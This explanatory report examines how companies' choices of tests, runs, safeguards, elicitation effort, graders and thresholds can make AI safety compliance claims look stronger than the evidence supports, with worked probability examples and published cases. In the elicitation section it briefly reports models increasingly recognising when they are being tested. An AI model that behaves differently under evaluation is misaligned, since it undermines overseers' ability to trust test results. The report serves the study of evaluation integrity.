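# Selective testing behind claims of compliance with AI safety standards

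## What does a claim of compliance with an AI safety standard assert?

Companies that build or sell artificial intelligence (AI) systems often publicly claim to meet a safety standard. One company may say that it is certified to ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI inside an organisation. Another may say that it follows the AI Risk Management Framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), and a developer of large models may say that it has followed its own safety rules. A compliance claim is a statement that an organisation, process or AI system meets the requirements of a named standard, law or policy. Such a claim can be literally true and still give little reason to think a system is safe, because the company often chooses the tests, the conditions and the pass mark.

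US policy now relies on claims of this kind. On 29 September 2026, technology executives met at the White House to sign a non-binding Accord on Super Intelligence (the federal government's new term for AI). The accord commits developers of the most advanced models to internal controls, stress tests and independent third-party evaluators, according to Leong's *Trump Order Renames AI To Super Intelligence* (2026). In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) described the terms more bluntly, saying companies were to press ahead, project optimism and police themselves. By early December, AI labs had agreed to hire external safety auditors before the end of the year, Stan (2026) reported in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. The value of an auditor's approval will depend on exactly what the auditor approves.

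### The parts of a claim

Suppose a company advertises, "Our assistant meets standard X." This claim has five parts, most of them unstated. The usual vocabulary for them comes from *Conformity assessment* (2020), a set of definitions published jointly by the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). Conformity assessment is any procedure for showing that something fulfils stated requirements. Showing that requirements are fulfilled is different from fulfilling them, and the 2004 edition reserved the word "compliance" for fulfilling them.

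The first part of the claim is the system it covers. "Our assistant" could mean last spring's version or today's. It could also mean the bare model or the model together with its safeguards, which are measures such as refusal training, filters and monitoring that limit harmful use. Safeguards can change the results enough that developers sometimes report them both ways. *When an Evaluation Becomes a Claim* (Samadi, 2026) describes how Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.6 against malicious instructions hidden in web pages and files, and published the attackers' success rates with and without safeguards. A low rate with safeguards on describes the whole product, so a customer who runs the model without those safeguards cannot rely on it.

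ISO/IEC allow a requirement to be detailed or general. Standard X might require that the assistant refuse to explain how to build weapons, or only that the company manage the risk of misuse appropriately. The general version leaves the company far more room to decide what counts as meeting it.

The test procedure specifies which questions to ask, how many, in which languages, with what tools and with how many attempts. The threshold is the result that counts as a pass. Finally, somebody has to judge the results. ISO/IEC splits this into a review, a decision on whether the results show that the requirement is fulfilled, and an attestation, which means issuing a statement of that decision. One team can do all three.

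With the missing details included, the advertisement might read: "Version 4 of our assistant, with its filters on, refused all 50 requests for weapons instructions in a test that our safety team wrote in English. The team made each request once and had decided beforehand that a single harmful answer would mean failure." This may be good evidence, but it is a much narrower claim than "our assistant meets standard X". A buyer who plans to use the assistant in Portuguese can see that the test didn't cover that language.

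### Who judges, and who judges the judges

ISO/IEC classify conformity assessment by the assessor's relation to what is assessed. In first-party assessment, the provider checks its own product or organisation, as in the example above. In second-party assessment, the assessor has a user's interest, such as a bank trying out the assistant before buying it, a consumer association, or a regulator acting to protect consumers. In third-party assessment, the assessor is a body that is independent of the provider and has no user interest.

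Under the ISO/IEC definitions, an assessment by an outside consultant is still first-party if the consultant works on the company's behalf and under its control. This is directly relevant to the auditors that the AI labs have agreed to hire. Paying an auditor does not necessarily give a lab control, since certifiers commonly charge the organisations they certify. A lab comes much closer to control if it picks the tests, limits the auditor's access and can veto the report.

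The name of the resulting statement also depends on the kind of assessor. A first-party statement is a declaration, while certification is a third-party statement about a product, process, system, person or organisation. Accreditation is a third-party statement that a certifier or laboratory is competent, impartial and consistent in a particular kind of assessment. So a company that sells an AI assistant may obtain certification, and its certifier may obtain accreditation. ISO does not certify anyone, so the common phrase "ISO-certified" is misleading if a reader takes it to mean that ISO inspected anything.

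For ISO/IEC 42001, the British accreditation body UKAS accredits the certifier BSI, which certifies organisations. BSI's *ISO/IEC 42001* advertises BSI as the first certifier to hold UKAS accreditation for this standard. Accreditation bodies assess certifiers against the rules in a companion standard, 42006, from ISO/IEC (2025). Certifiers can choose whether to seek accreditation, however, and ISO cautions that a certifier without it is not necessarily disreputable. Two companies can therefore both truthfully claim certification to ISO/IEC 42001 even though an outside body has checked only one of their certifiers.

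In the debate over the White House accord, Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, raised the same issue by asking who audits the AI auditors. Desai runs Schellman, which sells accredited AI assurance, and so has a commercial interest in the answer. The question is still fair, but accreditation answers only part of it, because a competent and impartial certifier still assesses against whatever requirements the standard contains.

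### Three kinds of yardstick

ISO/IEC 42001 is a management system standard, which means it covers how an organisation runs its processes rather than how a product must perform. The catalogue summary of the standard, *Information technology* (ISO/IEC, 2023), lists risk assessment, operational controls, internal audits and management reviews, and calls for measuring the performance of the management system. *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ) about ISO/IEC 42001* contrasts the standard with the European Union's AI Act, which concerns the safety of individual AI systems. A 42001 certificate can show that a company has an orderly way of deciding how to test its assistant, but the standard does not set a share of dangerous requests that the assistant must refuse.

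NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023), which the agency is revising, is voluntary guidance for organisations of any size and sector. It groups work on AI risk under the headings govern, map, measure and manage. *Framing Risk* (2023), the framework's opening chapter, states that the framework "does not prescribe risk tolerance" and that organisations should define a reasonable tolerance themselves where no established guidelines exist. The chapter does call for development and deployment to stop safely when a system presents unacceptable risk, for example when severe harm is already occurring, but it gives no figure for what counts as unacceptable. Two companies could therefore follow the framework equally faithfully even if one tolerated a failure rate ten times the other's.

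A company safety policy is a developer's published rules on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what safeguards each level of capability requires. The research organisation METR compared twelve of these policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) and found that nine had capability thresholds, which are levels of a dangerous ability at which the policy requires further safeguards. OpenAI's policy, for example, sets one at the point where a model could give novices meaningful help in creating known biological or chemical threats. Some companies rely on numerical benchmarks, while Microsoft prefers qualitative descriptions because they are more flexible.

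Of the three standards, only the company policy contains anything like a pass mark for a model's behavior, and the company sets that mark. Recent law has not changed this much. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to publish and comply with a framework describing their thresholds, and the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI asks signatories to define measurable risk tiers. In the provisions METR quotes, both let the developer decide where to set these limits. A policy may even leave open how to determine whether a model has crossed them. Samadi notes that Anthropic acknowledges in the third version of its policy that it cannot yet specify in much detail which evaluations will settle this, and commits to arguing the case for safety instead.

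### The vocabulary of testing

Under the ISO/IEC definition, a test determines one or more characteristics of an object according to a procedure. AI developers more often say "evaluation". A benchmark is a fixed, repeatable test, made up of a set of tasks and a scoring rule, that lets people compare models. Samadi points out that a score that looks objective still depends on somebody's choice of task, scoring rule, prompt format, model configuration and success condition.

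Red-teaming is less regular. Testers play the attacker and look for ways to make a system misbehave. Finding a failure shows that it is possible, but the significance of finding none depends largely on the effort and skill that went into the search. Google DeepMind found, in a report that Samadi discusses, that a defence can look stronger than it is when testers reuse old attacks without adapting them to that defence.

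Elicitation is the effort testers make, through prompts, tools, extra training or repeated attempts, to bring out what a model can do. It matters most in tests for dangerous capabilities, where companies have less incentive to do it well. A company demonstrating its model's programming ability wants a high score and will work for it, but when it tests whether the model can help with a biological weapon, a low score is more convenient, and weak elicitation tends to produce one. Barnett and Thiergart (2024) warn in *Declare and Justify* that weak elicitation leads evaluators to wrongly conclude that a system cannot do a task. According to Samadi, OpenAI's policy treats the result of even a serious one-time effort as a lower bound, because later techniques may draw out more.

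Testers cannot ask a model to help build a real weapon and see whether it works, so they use a proxy test, which measures something easier to test in place of the capability or risk of real concern. A set of questions about laboratory protocols is one example. Barnett and Thiergart state that failing the proxy is reassuring only if success at the proxy is necessary for success at the dangerous task. If someone could build the weapon without the protocols in the quiz, a poor score proves very little about whether the model could help them.

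Developers usually publish the results in a system card, a report released with a model that describes its tests, risks and safeguards (some companies call it a model card or model report). A system card condenses the results. In the card for GPT-4o, for example, OpenAI rated the model's persuasive abilities "medium" risk. According to Samadi, the tests had found that voice conversations were low risk and that text had only "marginally" crossed into medium. OpenAI published these findings along with the label, so readers could see the basis for the rating, which the label alone would not have shown them.

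### What makes a test procedure selective

A selective test procedure is an undisclosed choice of tests, settings, runs or thresholds that makes a pass more likely than the full relevant set would. Suppose the invented assistant gives a harmful answer to 2 per cent of weapons requests, each independently of the others. The chance that it gets through 50 requests without a harmful answer is 0.98 to the power of 50, or about 36 per cent. If the company runs the test three times and publishes a run with no failures without mentioning the others, the chance that it has such a run to publish is 1 − (1 − 0.36)³, or about 74 per cent. This roughly doubles the company's chance of being able to say that the assistant passed, without making the assistant any safer.

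This differs from fabricating evidence. A company that invents a test result or removes a harmful answer from the log has published something false, and an inspector with the original records could catch it by comparing them with the published figures. In the example, every published figure is correct, so an inspector who checked only the clean run would find nothing wrong.

Openly narrowing the scope of a claim also differs from selective testing, because the company discloses the limits. A company may have good reasons to test only in English or only with filters on, and if it says so, readers can decide whether the result covers their case. ISO/IEC call the range that a statement covers the "scope of attestation". The limits need to appear alongside the claim. If they are in an annex and the advertisement reads "our assistant meets standard X", most readers will see only the broad version.

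Poor tests chosen in good faith are harder to distinguish from selective ones. Evaluators may overlook a threat, rely on an invalid proxy, or not know of a prompting method that would have brought out more. Barnett and Thiergart think that many of the assumptions behind current AI evaluations cannot yet be well justified, which would make such honest failures common. Whether the testing was selective depends on which results and tests the company knew about. If it ran and described the only relevant test it knew of, the test may be bad, but the company did not choose it over a less flattering one. The procedure was selective if the company left out two failed runs, or did not mention a harder test that it knew of and had reason to think the model would fail.

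Selective testing can mislead a buyer even when nobody means to deceive. An engineer might throw out the two failed runs in the sincere but mistaken belief that a software fault spoiled them. Suppose the buyer initially thinks the assistant is equally likely to be flawless or to have the 2 per cent failure rate. After one clean run from a single attempt, the buyer should put the probability of "flawless" at about 73 per cent. If the clean run came out of three attempts, the figure is only about 57 per cent. A buyer who has heard of only one run will settle on 73 per cent whether or not the engineer meant to deceive. NIST likewise lists gaming alongside oversimplification and unexpected uses among the ways a measurement of risk can go wrong. Motive may matter a good deal for blame, but to correct the estimate the buyer needs to know how many times the company ran the test.

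## How can the choice of tests turn a weak result into a pass?

A company that wants to say its model passed a safety test must first make at least ten choices. It picks the risks to test for, the benchmarks and the parts of them to run, the version of the model, and whether the safeguards are on. It decides how much effort to put into elicitation, how many runs to do, who or what grades the answers, and which statistic sums them up. It sets a threshold, before or after seeing the results, and it chooses what to publish. These choices are unavoidable, and often several options are reasonable. Together they can change a result a lot, even when every reported number is accurate.

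Much of the evidence on how far the choice of tests can change a result comes from 2024 and 2025 and covers models that newer ones have surpassed. But the arithmetic behind those scores still holds, and studies from 2026 find similar effects in newer data.

### Risks, benchmarks and subsets

Suppose there are ten tests, each covering a different risk, and a model has a 70 per cent chance of passing each one, independently of the rest. It has a 2.8 per cent chance of passing all ten (0.7 to the power of 10) and a 95 per cent chance of passing at least five. A company that runs all ten and reports only five passes can therefore nearly always announce that its model "passed five independent safety tests". If the company had to name the five in advance, the model would have a 17 per cent chance of passing them all (0.7 to the power of 5).

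The example is extreme because its tests are independent. If a model that fails one test tends to fail the others too, the company gains less by picking among them, and it would gain nothing if the tests always agreed. Selection helps the company most when the tests measure different things, which is also when the reader loses the most information from a missing test.

No list of risks is complete, so an omission proves little by itself. Barnett and Thiergart think developers may be able to show that they have covered the ways people could misuse a model, at least with enough help from experts on the threat. They are much more doubtful that developers can do the same for harm a model causes by acting on its own, since it might find a route its testers never considered.

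Running only part of a benchmark raises the same problem on a smaller scale. RE-Bench, a suite from METR, has seven research-engineering tasks in machine learning, and there are 35 ways to choose four of them. Anthropic ran a modified set of four on Claude 3.7 Sonnet in 2025 and named them in the system card, so readers can at least see which tasks are missing. To test software engineering, it used 42 problems from the SWE-bench Verified benchmark that it expected would take a person more than an hour. Harder problems lower the score, and a low score was reassuring here because Anthropic wanted to rule out that the model could do long engineering tasks unaided. But the threat also involved long tasks, so Anthropic could have chosen these problems because they were relevant or because they made a low score more likely, and the choice alone can't show which reason decided it.

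The same system card describes testing that stopped early. The model solved 13 of 23 easy hacking challenges and 4 of 13 medium ones, and Anthropic did not run the hardest ones. Its stated rule for running them depended mainly on success at medium challenges in several categories. The rule saves money, and it makes sense if challenges that are harder for people are also harder for models.

Companies also retire tests. Anthropic wrote that Claude 3.7 Sonnet had done so well on a set of biology questions that it no longer considered them valid for ruling out danger. A test that every new model beats is of little use for measuring progress, but its results may be the evidence that a model is dangerous. According to *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, a critical essay on danger testing, Anthropic's report on its next generation of models placed them below the threshold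 on this test without mentioning that the company had stopped considering it valid for ruling out danger.

### Versions, and the best of many

Near the end of development, a company usually has several candidate versions of a model. Suppose it has two equally good versions whose results are independent, and it reports the better result on each test. Its chance of passing each test in the earlier example rises from 70 to 91 per cent, because it now fails only if both versions fail. Its chance of passing all ten tests rises from 2.8 to 39 per cent, although neither version is any safer and the ten passes may be split between them. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) quotes Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, as saying that Meta's team did something like this with the Llama 4 models in 2025, using different models for different benchmarks to get better results. Those benchmarks measured ability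 rather than safety, but the method would work equally well for a safety claim.

Picking the best of several candidates tends to raise the reported score even if they are all identical, because their scores vary by chance. Suppose a company does ten independent runs with the same true score and normally distributed noise. The chance that all ten stay below some level is the chance for one run, raised to the tenth power. This equals one half when each run has a 93.3 per cent chance of staying below the level, which puts the level 1.5 standard deviations above the true score. The best of ten runs is therefore typically about that far above the true score (the average is 1.54 standard deviations). If the true score is 60 and the noise has a standard deviation of 3 points, the company can expect a best run of nearly 65. In a test for dangerous abilities, where a low score is more convenient,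 it can expect a lowest run of about 55.

The best-known study of this effect is *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025), which examines Chatbot Arena, a public site that rates models by having users vote between two anonymous answers. The study combined data on two million of these contests, covering 243 models from 42 providers. It found that the site let some providers test several variants privately and publish only the score they liked. Meta tested 27 private variants before releasing Llama 4. Several of the researchers disclose that they work at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard.

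"The Leaderboard Illusion" also reports an experiment on Chatbot Arena in which two identical copies of one model, Aya-Vision-8B, received ratings of 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. Two slightly different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them.

Arena, which runs the site, replied that the error margins for the identical copies overlap. They do, and with margins of roughly 20 points either way, a 17-point gap could easily arise by chance. But a provider that keeps only the better score benefits from that chance variation. If the margins are 95 per cent intervals, keeping the higher of two identical entries adds about 6 points on average.

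It is harder to tell from the 2025 exchange how much a provider gains by testing larger numbers of variants. Singh and colleagues simulated the gain but reported it inconsistently, as about 100 points for 10 variants in one place and about 50 points for 20 in another. Arena objected that the result depended entirely on how much variation they had assumed. It estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, shrinking towards zero as new votes came in. Arena also argued that a provider who uses the site to find a better model has done nothing wrong, which is true to the extent that the variants really differ in quality.

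A later study, *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026), supports Arena on the size of the effect, but only for human votes. It estimates what a developer gains by keeping the best of 27 variants, multiplying the expected maximum of 27 normal draws by the noise in the ratings. The gain is 10 points with about 3,500 human votes per model, but 41 points with one fixed AI judge and prompt, because more votes average out random variation among voters but not the biases of a single judge and prompt. Many safety tests use an automated grader and a fixed set of prompts, so the larger figure may be the better guide to them.

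Variants of one model also resemble each other, which limits the gain from picking the best score. Yang and Chen (2026), in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, calculate that luck raises the best score among 27 related variants about as much as it would among 5 to 19 unrelated ones, depending on how similar the variants are. They then checked 394 claims from another leaderboard that one model outranks the next. In 391 cases, the lead was too small to be statistical evidence even if nobody had tested hidden variants.

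Ranking produces some of this bias by itself. In *SOTA or Luck?*, Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) repeatedly resampled tasks from 14 benchmarks and re-ranked the models to measure how much luck had raised the leader's score. Luck added between 0.09 and 3.86 percentage points. On SWE-bench Verified it added 0.9 points, more than the median gain of 0.8 that put a new model in the lead during 2025. A winning score is therefore likely to be somewhat too high even when the company is entirely honest.

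### Safeguards on or off

A company can test a model with its safeguards on and with them off. The second test shows how much help somebody could get after evading or removing the safeguards. Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues at FAR.AI, a safety research organisation, tried to measure both on four models in *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (2025). They had no access to versions without safeguards, so as a proxy they gave the released models about 400 multiple-choice chemistry questions that relate to dangerous knowledge but are mild enough that the models almost never refuse. For the test with safeguards on, they had GPT-4o rewrite the questions as open requests of the kind a malicious user might make, kept the 39 that a filter classed as unsafe, and used an automated grader to judge whether each model complied.

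OpenAI's o1 and GPT-4o answered 70 to 75 per cent of the chemistry questions correctly, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 55 per cent and Gemini 1.5 Pro 45 per cent. GPT-4o complied with half of the dangerous requests, and the other three models with 10 to 15 per cent. Judged only by their chemistry scores, o1 and GPT-4o look equally worrying, even though GPT-4o complied with far more dangerous requests. If only refusals are tested, o1 looks as safe as Gemini 1.5 Pro, but it answered far more of the chemistry questions correctly and so could give an attacker more help if its safeguards failed.

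The sample had only 39 requests, so a compliance rate of 10 to 15 per cent means four to six requests. Five out of 39 is compatible with a true rate from about 6 to 27 per cent. The gap between GPT-4o and the others is unlikely to be due to chance, but the study provides little evidence about how the other three rank.

A company might answer that it needs to show only that its model lacks dangerous abilities or that the model reliably refuses harmful requests, not both. Bowen and colleagues accept that either argument could support a decision to release a model. They still want both results, because untested safeguards may be needed for the next model and because attackers do get past safeguards. The second reason seems to me stronger than it first looks in a compliance claim, where the company chooses its argument after seeing both results.

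When a model refuses a request during a test for dangerous abilities, OpenAI now counts the refusal as a success at the dangerous task, according to a passage from the GPT-6 Astra system card quoted in the commentary *GPT-6 Astra*. This gives an upper limit on what the model can do. The method is cautious, but it makes results harder to compare, and the commentary suggests that a few of the apparent jumps in ability may come from the adjustment.

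### How much elicitation

The clearest evidence on elicitation comes from CyberSecEval 2, a hacking benchmark that Meta published in 2024. Meta's researchers found that no language model did well on it and concluded that models at the time were unlikely to disrupt cyber attack and defence. They had given each model a program's source code and told it to answer immediately, without reasoning first. Glazunov and Brand (2024), of Google's security research team Project Zero, repeated the tests but let the models reason at length, run code, use a debugger and check their own solutions.

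On one group of tasks, which involve overflowing a program's memory, OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo had scored 0.05 in Meta's paper. Glazunov and Brand varied both the setup and the number of attempts:

| GPT-4 Turbo, score out of 1 | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 20 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's original prompt | 0.02 | 0.12 | 0.20 |
| With reasoning and tools | 0.71 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Twenty attempts with the original prompt achieved far less than one attempt with better tools. The original prompt also never told the model that it had to exploit a flaw in the program. When Glazunov and Brand added a sentence saying so, the best score of a smaller model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, rose from 0.26 to 0.72.

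Meta's conclusion may still have been right at the time, since Glazunov and Brand themselves thought that models needed substantial progress before they could affect the daily work of security researchers. But the low scores were poor evidence for that conclusion. According to *New website analyzing AI companies' model evals*, Meta's next version of the benchmark kept the same method but listed the lack of reasoning and tools as a limitation, so readers could discount the scores.

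The comparison on RE-Bench is harder to interpret. Anthropic's score for Claude 3.7 Sonnet on its four tasks was 0.24, on a scale where 0 is the solution the model starts from and 1 is an expert's. The critical essay on danger testing reports that Anthropic got 0.21 from the preceding model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while METR had got 0.51 from that model on the same tasks. The gap between the two testers' scores for Claude 3.5 Sonnet was ten times the gap between Anthropic's scores for the two models. Anthropic warned that differences in infrastructure meant its scores were not directly comparable with METR's. The essay acknowledges elsewhere that METR's way of reporting scores may explain part of the gap, and that Anthropic ran one task only four times. Elicitation probably accounts for some of the difference, but nobody has shown how much.

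The benchmark has since become too easy for models. Stanford AIMS Lab's *RE-Bench* lists a success rate of 97 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6. However, it scores each attempt as pass or fail, so this figure is not on the same scale as 0.21 and 0.51.

Barnett and Thiergart suggest that, when testing for misuse, developers can make elicitation convincing by giving testers more than an attacker would have, such as a model without safety training and the means to train it further. Models also increasingly recognise tests. Anthropic found in 2026 that suspicions of being tested appeared significantly more often in Claude Sonnet 5's output than in its predecessors', with only modest effects on its behaviour so far.

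### How many runs

A test with no failures is stronger evidence of safety when it includes more requests. Suppose a model gives no harmful answer to n dangerous requests. If its true failure rate is p and the answers are independent, the chance of this result is (1 − p)ⁿ. At the usual 95 per cent confidence level, the highest failure rate the tester cannot rule out is the value of p that makes this chance 5 per cent. Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n.

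Zero failures in 300 trials therefore allows a true failure rate of about 1 per cent. Zero failures in 50, as in the invented advertisement for an AI assistant, allows about 6 per cent. The rule also applies only to requests like those in the test. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) acknowledges that an absence of observed failures in its own alignment tests does not establish reliability across settings.

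A 1 per cent rate of harmful answers may be tolerable for a customer who asks once. But if someone makes 100 independent attempts, the chance of at least one harmful answer is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63 per cent. The chance may be lower if they repeat the same request, since a model that refuses once will often refuse again, and higher if they change approach after each refusal. A company could publish 1 per cent or 63 per cent for the same model, depending on whether it reports the failure rate per attempt or per attacker who makes 100 attempts.

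Running only a few trials also makes it hard to tell a pass from a fail. In one of Anthropic's tests of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the model had to write a program that removes near-duplicate entries from a file. It succeeded in 4 out of 30 trials, or 13 per cent, which Anthropic described as below its threshold of 20 per cent but close to it. A model with a true success rate of 20 per cent would succeed in 4 or fewer of 30 trials about one time in four.

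The way a developer counts repeated attempts also affects the result. If a model solves a task one time in ten, its average score is 0.1, but given ten attempts it will solve the task at least once 65 per cent of the time. The critical essay reports that Google DeepMind first gave a score of about 0.15 on its one test of AI research ability, then recalculated it to allow several attempts and got about 0.72. Anthropic had at one time planned to count a task as passed if the model succeeded once in ten tries, because it reasoned that developers could probably improve such a model easily. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it instead averaged the runs on its software tasks, which gave 23 per cent, below the threshold of 50.

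Averaging is reasonable if a user gets one try or can't tell a good answer from a bad one. But when Anthropic launched the same model, some of its published science and mathematics scores came from generating 256 answers and picking the best with a scoring model, according to *Anthropic releases Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking*. Anthropic also published single-attempt scores and said which were which. Still, a reader who wants to know what a determined user could get from the model would want the danger tests to pick the best of many answers too.

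The practice of reporting the best setting continues. Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (2026) reported that OpenAI's announcement of GPT-6 Astra described its scores as "the maximum at any effort", meaning the best result across the settings for how long the model reasons. Readers can allow for this because OpenAI disclosed it. But two Stanford researchers told Fortune that the system card did not always properly explain how OpenAI had run the tests.

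### Graders and statistics

Grading errors can lower or raise a model's score. In another part of CyberSecEval 2, the model had to make a program crash. Glazunov and Brand added a tool that detects memory errors more consistently, and GPT-4 Turbo's score for a single attempt rose from 0.16 to 0.32 before they gave it any help with reasoning. They later noticed that many of the programs contained an unintended shortcut, a simple check that almost any odd input would trip. After they removed the check, the model's best score fell from 0.76 to 0.55.

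Corrections after publication are usually smaller. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 4.6 reports that a better cheating detector found nine more illegitimate solutions on a web-search benchmark, which lowered the score from 74.72 to 74.01 per cent. Anthropic rechecked only the best-scoring of its single-agent setups. That is reasonable when the best score is the one reported, but a company that looks for errors only in results it dislikes will have a biased set of results even if every correction is right.

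An average can hide a failure in one category. Suppose an assistant gives harmful answers to 1 per cent of requests in each of nine categories and to 40 per cent in a tenth, such as requests about chemical weapons. With equal weights the average is (9 × 1 + 40) / 10, or 4.9 per cent, and the assistant meets a 5 per cent limit. If the company adds ten more categories with 1 per cent failures, the average falls to just under 3 per cent, although the assistant is no safer on chemical weapons. An average makes sense for accidents spread across ordinary use, particularly if the company weights the categories by how often they occur, but it makes little sense for deliberate misuse because the attacker chooses the category.

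The same problem comes up in tests with people. In trials for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, participants drew up a plan for acquiring a biological weapon, some with the help of a version of the model without safeguards. Anthropic had set an average score of 80 per cent among the assisted participants as the threshold for a dangerous capability. The two assisted groups averaged 50 and 57 per cent, but one participant scored 91 per cent. The highest score matters more than the average if the danger comes from the most able of many people who try, rather than from a typical novice. A single high score may also reflect the participant's own skill, and a larger trial could help to show whether it does.

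### The threshold and its date

Bowen and colleagues show that whether a model passes can depend on where the threshold is set. If 60 per cent on the chemistry questions is unacceptably high, o1 and GPT-4o know too much to be judged safe on the grounds of ignorance, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro do not. If anything up to 80 per cent is acceptable, all four models pass on knowledge. A later summary, *Mind the Mitigation Gap* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025), calls the thresholds arbitrary and purely illustrative. A company that chose its threshold after seeing the four scores could reach either verdict and give a plausible argument about risk to justify it.

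A test can also have a threshold that no score could reach. In the trials with biological plans, Anthropic treated a fivefold improvement over unassisted participants as a sign of significant added risk, and an improvement of up to 2.8 times as acceptable. The unassisted groups scored 24 and 27 per cent, so even a perfect score would have been only about a fourfold improvement. The test could still have shown an improvement of more than 2.8 times, but the actual result was about 2.1 times.

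Setting two thresholds for a test can be more honest than setting one, because it leaves room for an inconclusive result. On a set of long virology tasks, Anthropic would rule out the dangerous level of capability if a model scored below 50 per cent and rule it in if the model scored above 80 per cent. The model scored 69.7 per cent, and Anthropic reported the result as inconclusive. With a single threshold at 80 per cent, the same score would have been a pass.

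### Ordinary reasons for the same choices

Each of these choices can have an innocent explanation, and the published result rarely shows whether that explanation is true. To find out, an outsider has to look at records of how the company made the choice.

| Choice | Ordinary reason | Evidence that would help to tell it from selection |
|---|---|---|
| Risks | Some threats do not apply to the product | A list of excluded risks, with reasons that predate the tests |
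| Benchmarks and subsets | Cost, relevance, or tests that have become too easy | Results on the full set, or a harder replacement for a retired test |
| Model version | Testing takes weeks while training continues | One version named throughout, and a repeat of key tests on the released model |
| Safeguards | Customers use the protected product, and an unprotected copy is a security risk | Results with safeguards on and off |
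| Elicitation | Good tools take time to build | Similar effort in danger tests and in capability benchmarks |
| Runs | Computing costs, or software faults that spoil a run | A log of every run, and a rule for discarding runs that ignores their scores |
| Grader | Human graders are slow and disagree | A second grader's verdicts on a random sample |
| Statistic | An average is less noisy than a worst case | Results for each category beside the average |
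| Threshold | Understanding of the risk has improved | Dated versions of the threshold, with changes made before the results came in |
| Publication | Some details would help attackers or competitors | A count of withheld tests, and an outsider who has seen them |

The direction of the choices is also informative, because choices made for reasons of cost or noise should not consistently favour a pass. If ten choices were independent and each was equally likely to help or hurt the result, all ten would help about once in a thousand cases. Real choices are not independent, and a single concern such as relevance can push several of them the same way, so a one-sided pattern is a reason to ask questions rather than proof. Rerunning the test on the same model under the same conditions is a better check. If luck produced the published score, the new score will tend to fall back towards the true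 value.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) looked for signs that developers across the industry tune their models to published benchmarks or report scores selectively, and found none that were statistically significant. Either practice should make models look stronger on benchmarks for which at least one leading developer has published a score than on those for which none has. The study estimated each model's general ability from each group and compared the gap with the gaps produced by random splits of the benchmarks. This method can miss selective reporting because a benchmark counts as published once any leading developer has reported a score, even if others left out their bad scores. The study also deals with general ability, so it has little bearing on tests for dangerous abilities, where developers have an incentive to show low scores.

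## What do an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate and a claim to follow the NIST AI RMF show?

A company can hold an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate even if it chooses its tests selectively. The certificate shows that an outside auditor examined how the company manages its AI work and found that it met the standard's requirements. Those requirements cover who makes decisions about testing and what they have to document, but the company chooses the tests and the pass marks. A claim to follow NIST's AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF) is usually weaker evidence because no recognised certification supports it. But the framework has a provision on unmeasured risks that is more directly relevant to selective testing than any control listed in ISO/IEC 42001.

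### Scope, risk and the statement of applicability

The company first decides what the certificate will cover. Clause 4.3 of the standard requires it to set and record the boundaries of its management system. An "organisation", as ISO/IEC define it, can be part of a larger entity, so a certifier can certify a single department. *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ) about ISO/IEC 42001* states that a newly formed company may obtain a certificate before its business is fully running if it can produce evidence of its procedures, policies and governance.

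Suppose the company behind the invented assistant has one team that trains the model, another that builds the assistant and a third that adapts it for banks. The company could seek certification for only the team that builds the assistant. The certificate would be genuine, but a bank would learn very little from it about the version it was buying. The company may have a good reason to limit the certification, such as trying out the standard on one team first, and readers can see the limit in the scope statement.

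Within that scope, clause 6.1 requires the company to set criteria that separate acceptable risks from unacceptable ones, and to assess its AI risks against them. The assessment must consider consequences for individuals and societies as well as for the company. The company must also design the process so that repeated assessments can produce "consistent, valid and comparable results". This makes it harder to rate a risk high in March and low in June when nothing has changed. But it doesn't require strict criteria, because a company that always tolerates harmful answers to 5 per cent of dangerous requests is as consistent as one that always tolerates 0.1 per cent.

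Clause 6.1.3 covers what the company does about the risks it has found. The company chooses how to treat each risk and works out which controls it needs, a control being any measure that maintains or changes a risk. It compares these controls with a reference list in Annex A of the standard to check that it has not left out anything necessary. It then writes a statement of applicability, which lists the controls it applies and gives reasons for including some and excluding others. Finally, designated managers approve the treatment plan and accept the remaining risk.

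One permitted reason for excluding a control is that the company's own risk assessment found it unnecessary. This is often sensible, since a company that only buys finished models may have little use for the controls on preparing training data. But a company could also use this reason for convenience, for instance by rating the risk to outsiders as negligible and then excluding the control that gives them a way to report harm. An auditor can challenge the justification, but the argument will start from risk criteria that the company wrote.

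The statement of applicability therefore records omitted controls but not other omissions. If the company applies the control on testing, the statement will list it as included whether the company ran its test once or ran it three times and kept the best result. Customers may not see the statement either, because the standard requires the company to make the necessary controls available to interested parties "as appropriate", which leaves it a good deal of discretion.

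### What the standard requires of testing

Annex A of ISO/IEC 42001 lists 38 controls under nine headings, from AI policies and data to suppliers and customers. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Information Technology — Artificial Intelligence — Management System* (2024) reproduces the international text without deviations, including the full list. In *ISO 42001* (Sigman, 2025), a manager at the certifier Schellman describes certification as including compliance with the 38 controls. Under the annex, however, a company does not have to use all of them and can design its own, so two certified companies may be applying different sets.

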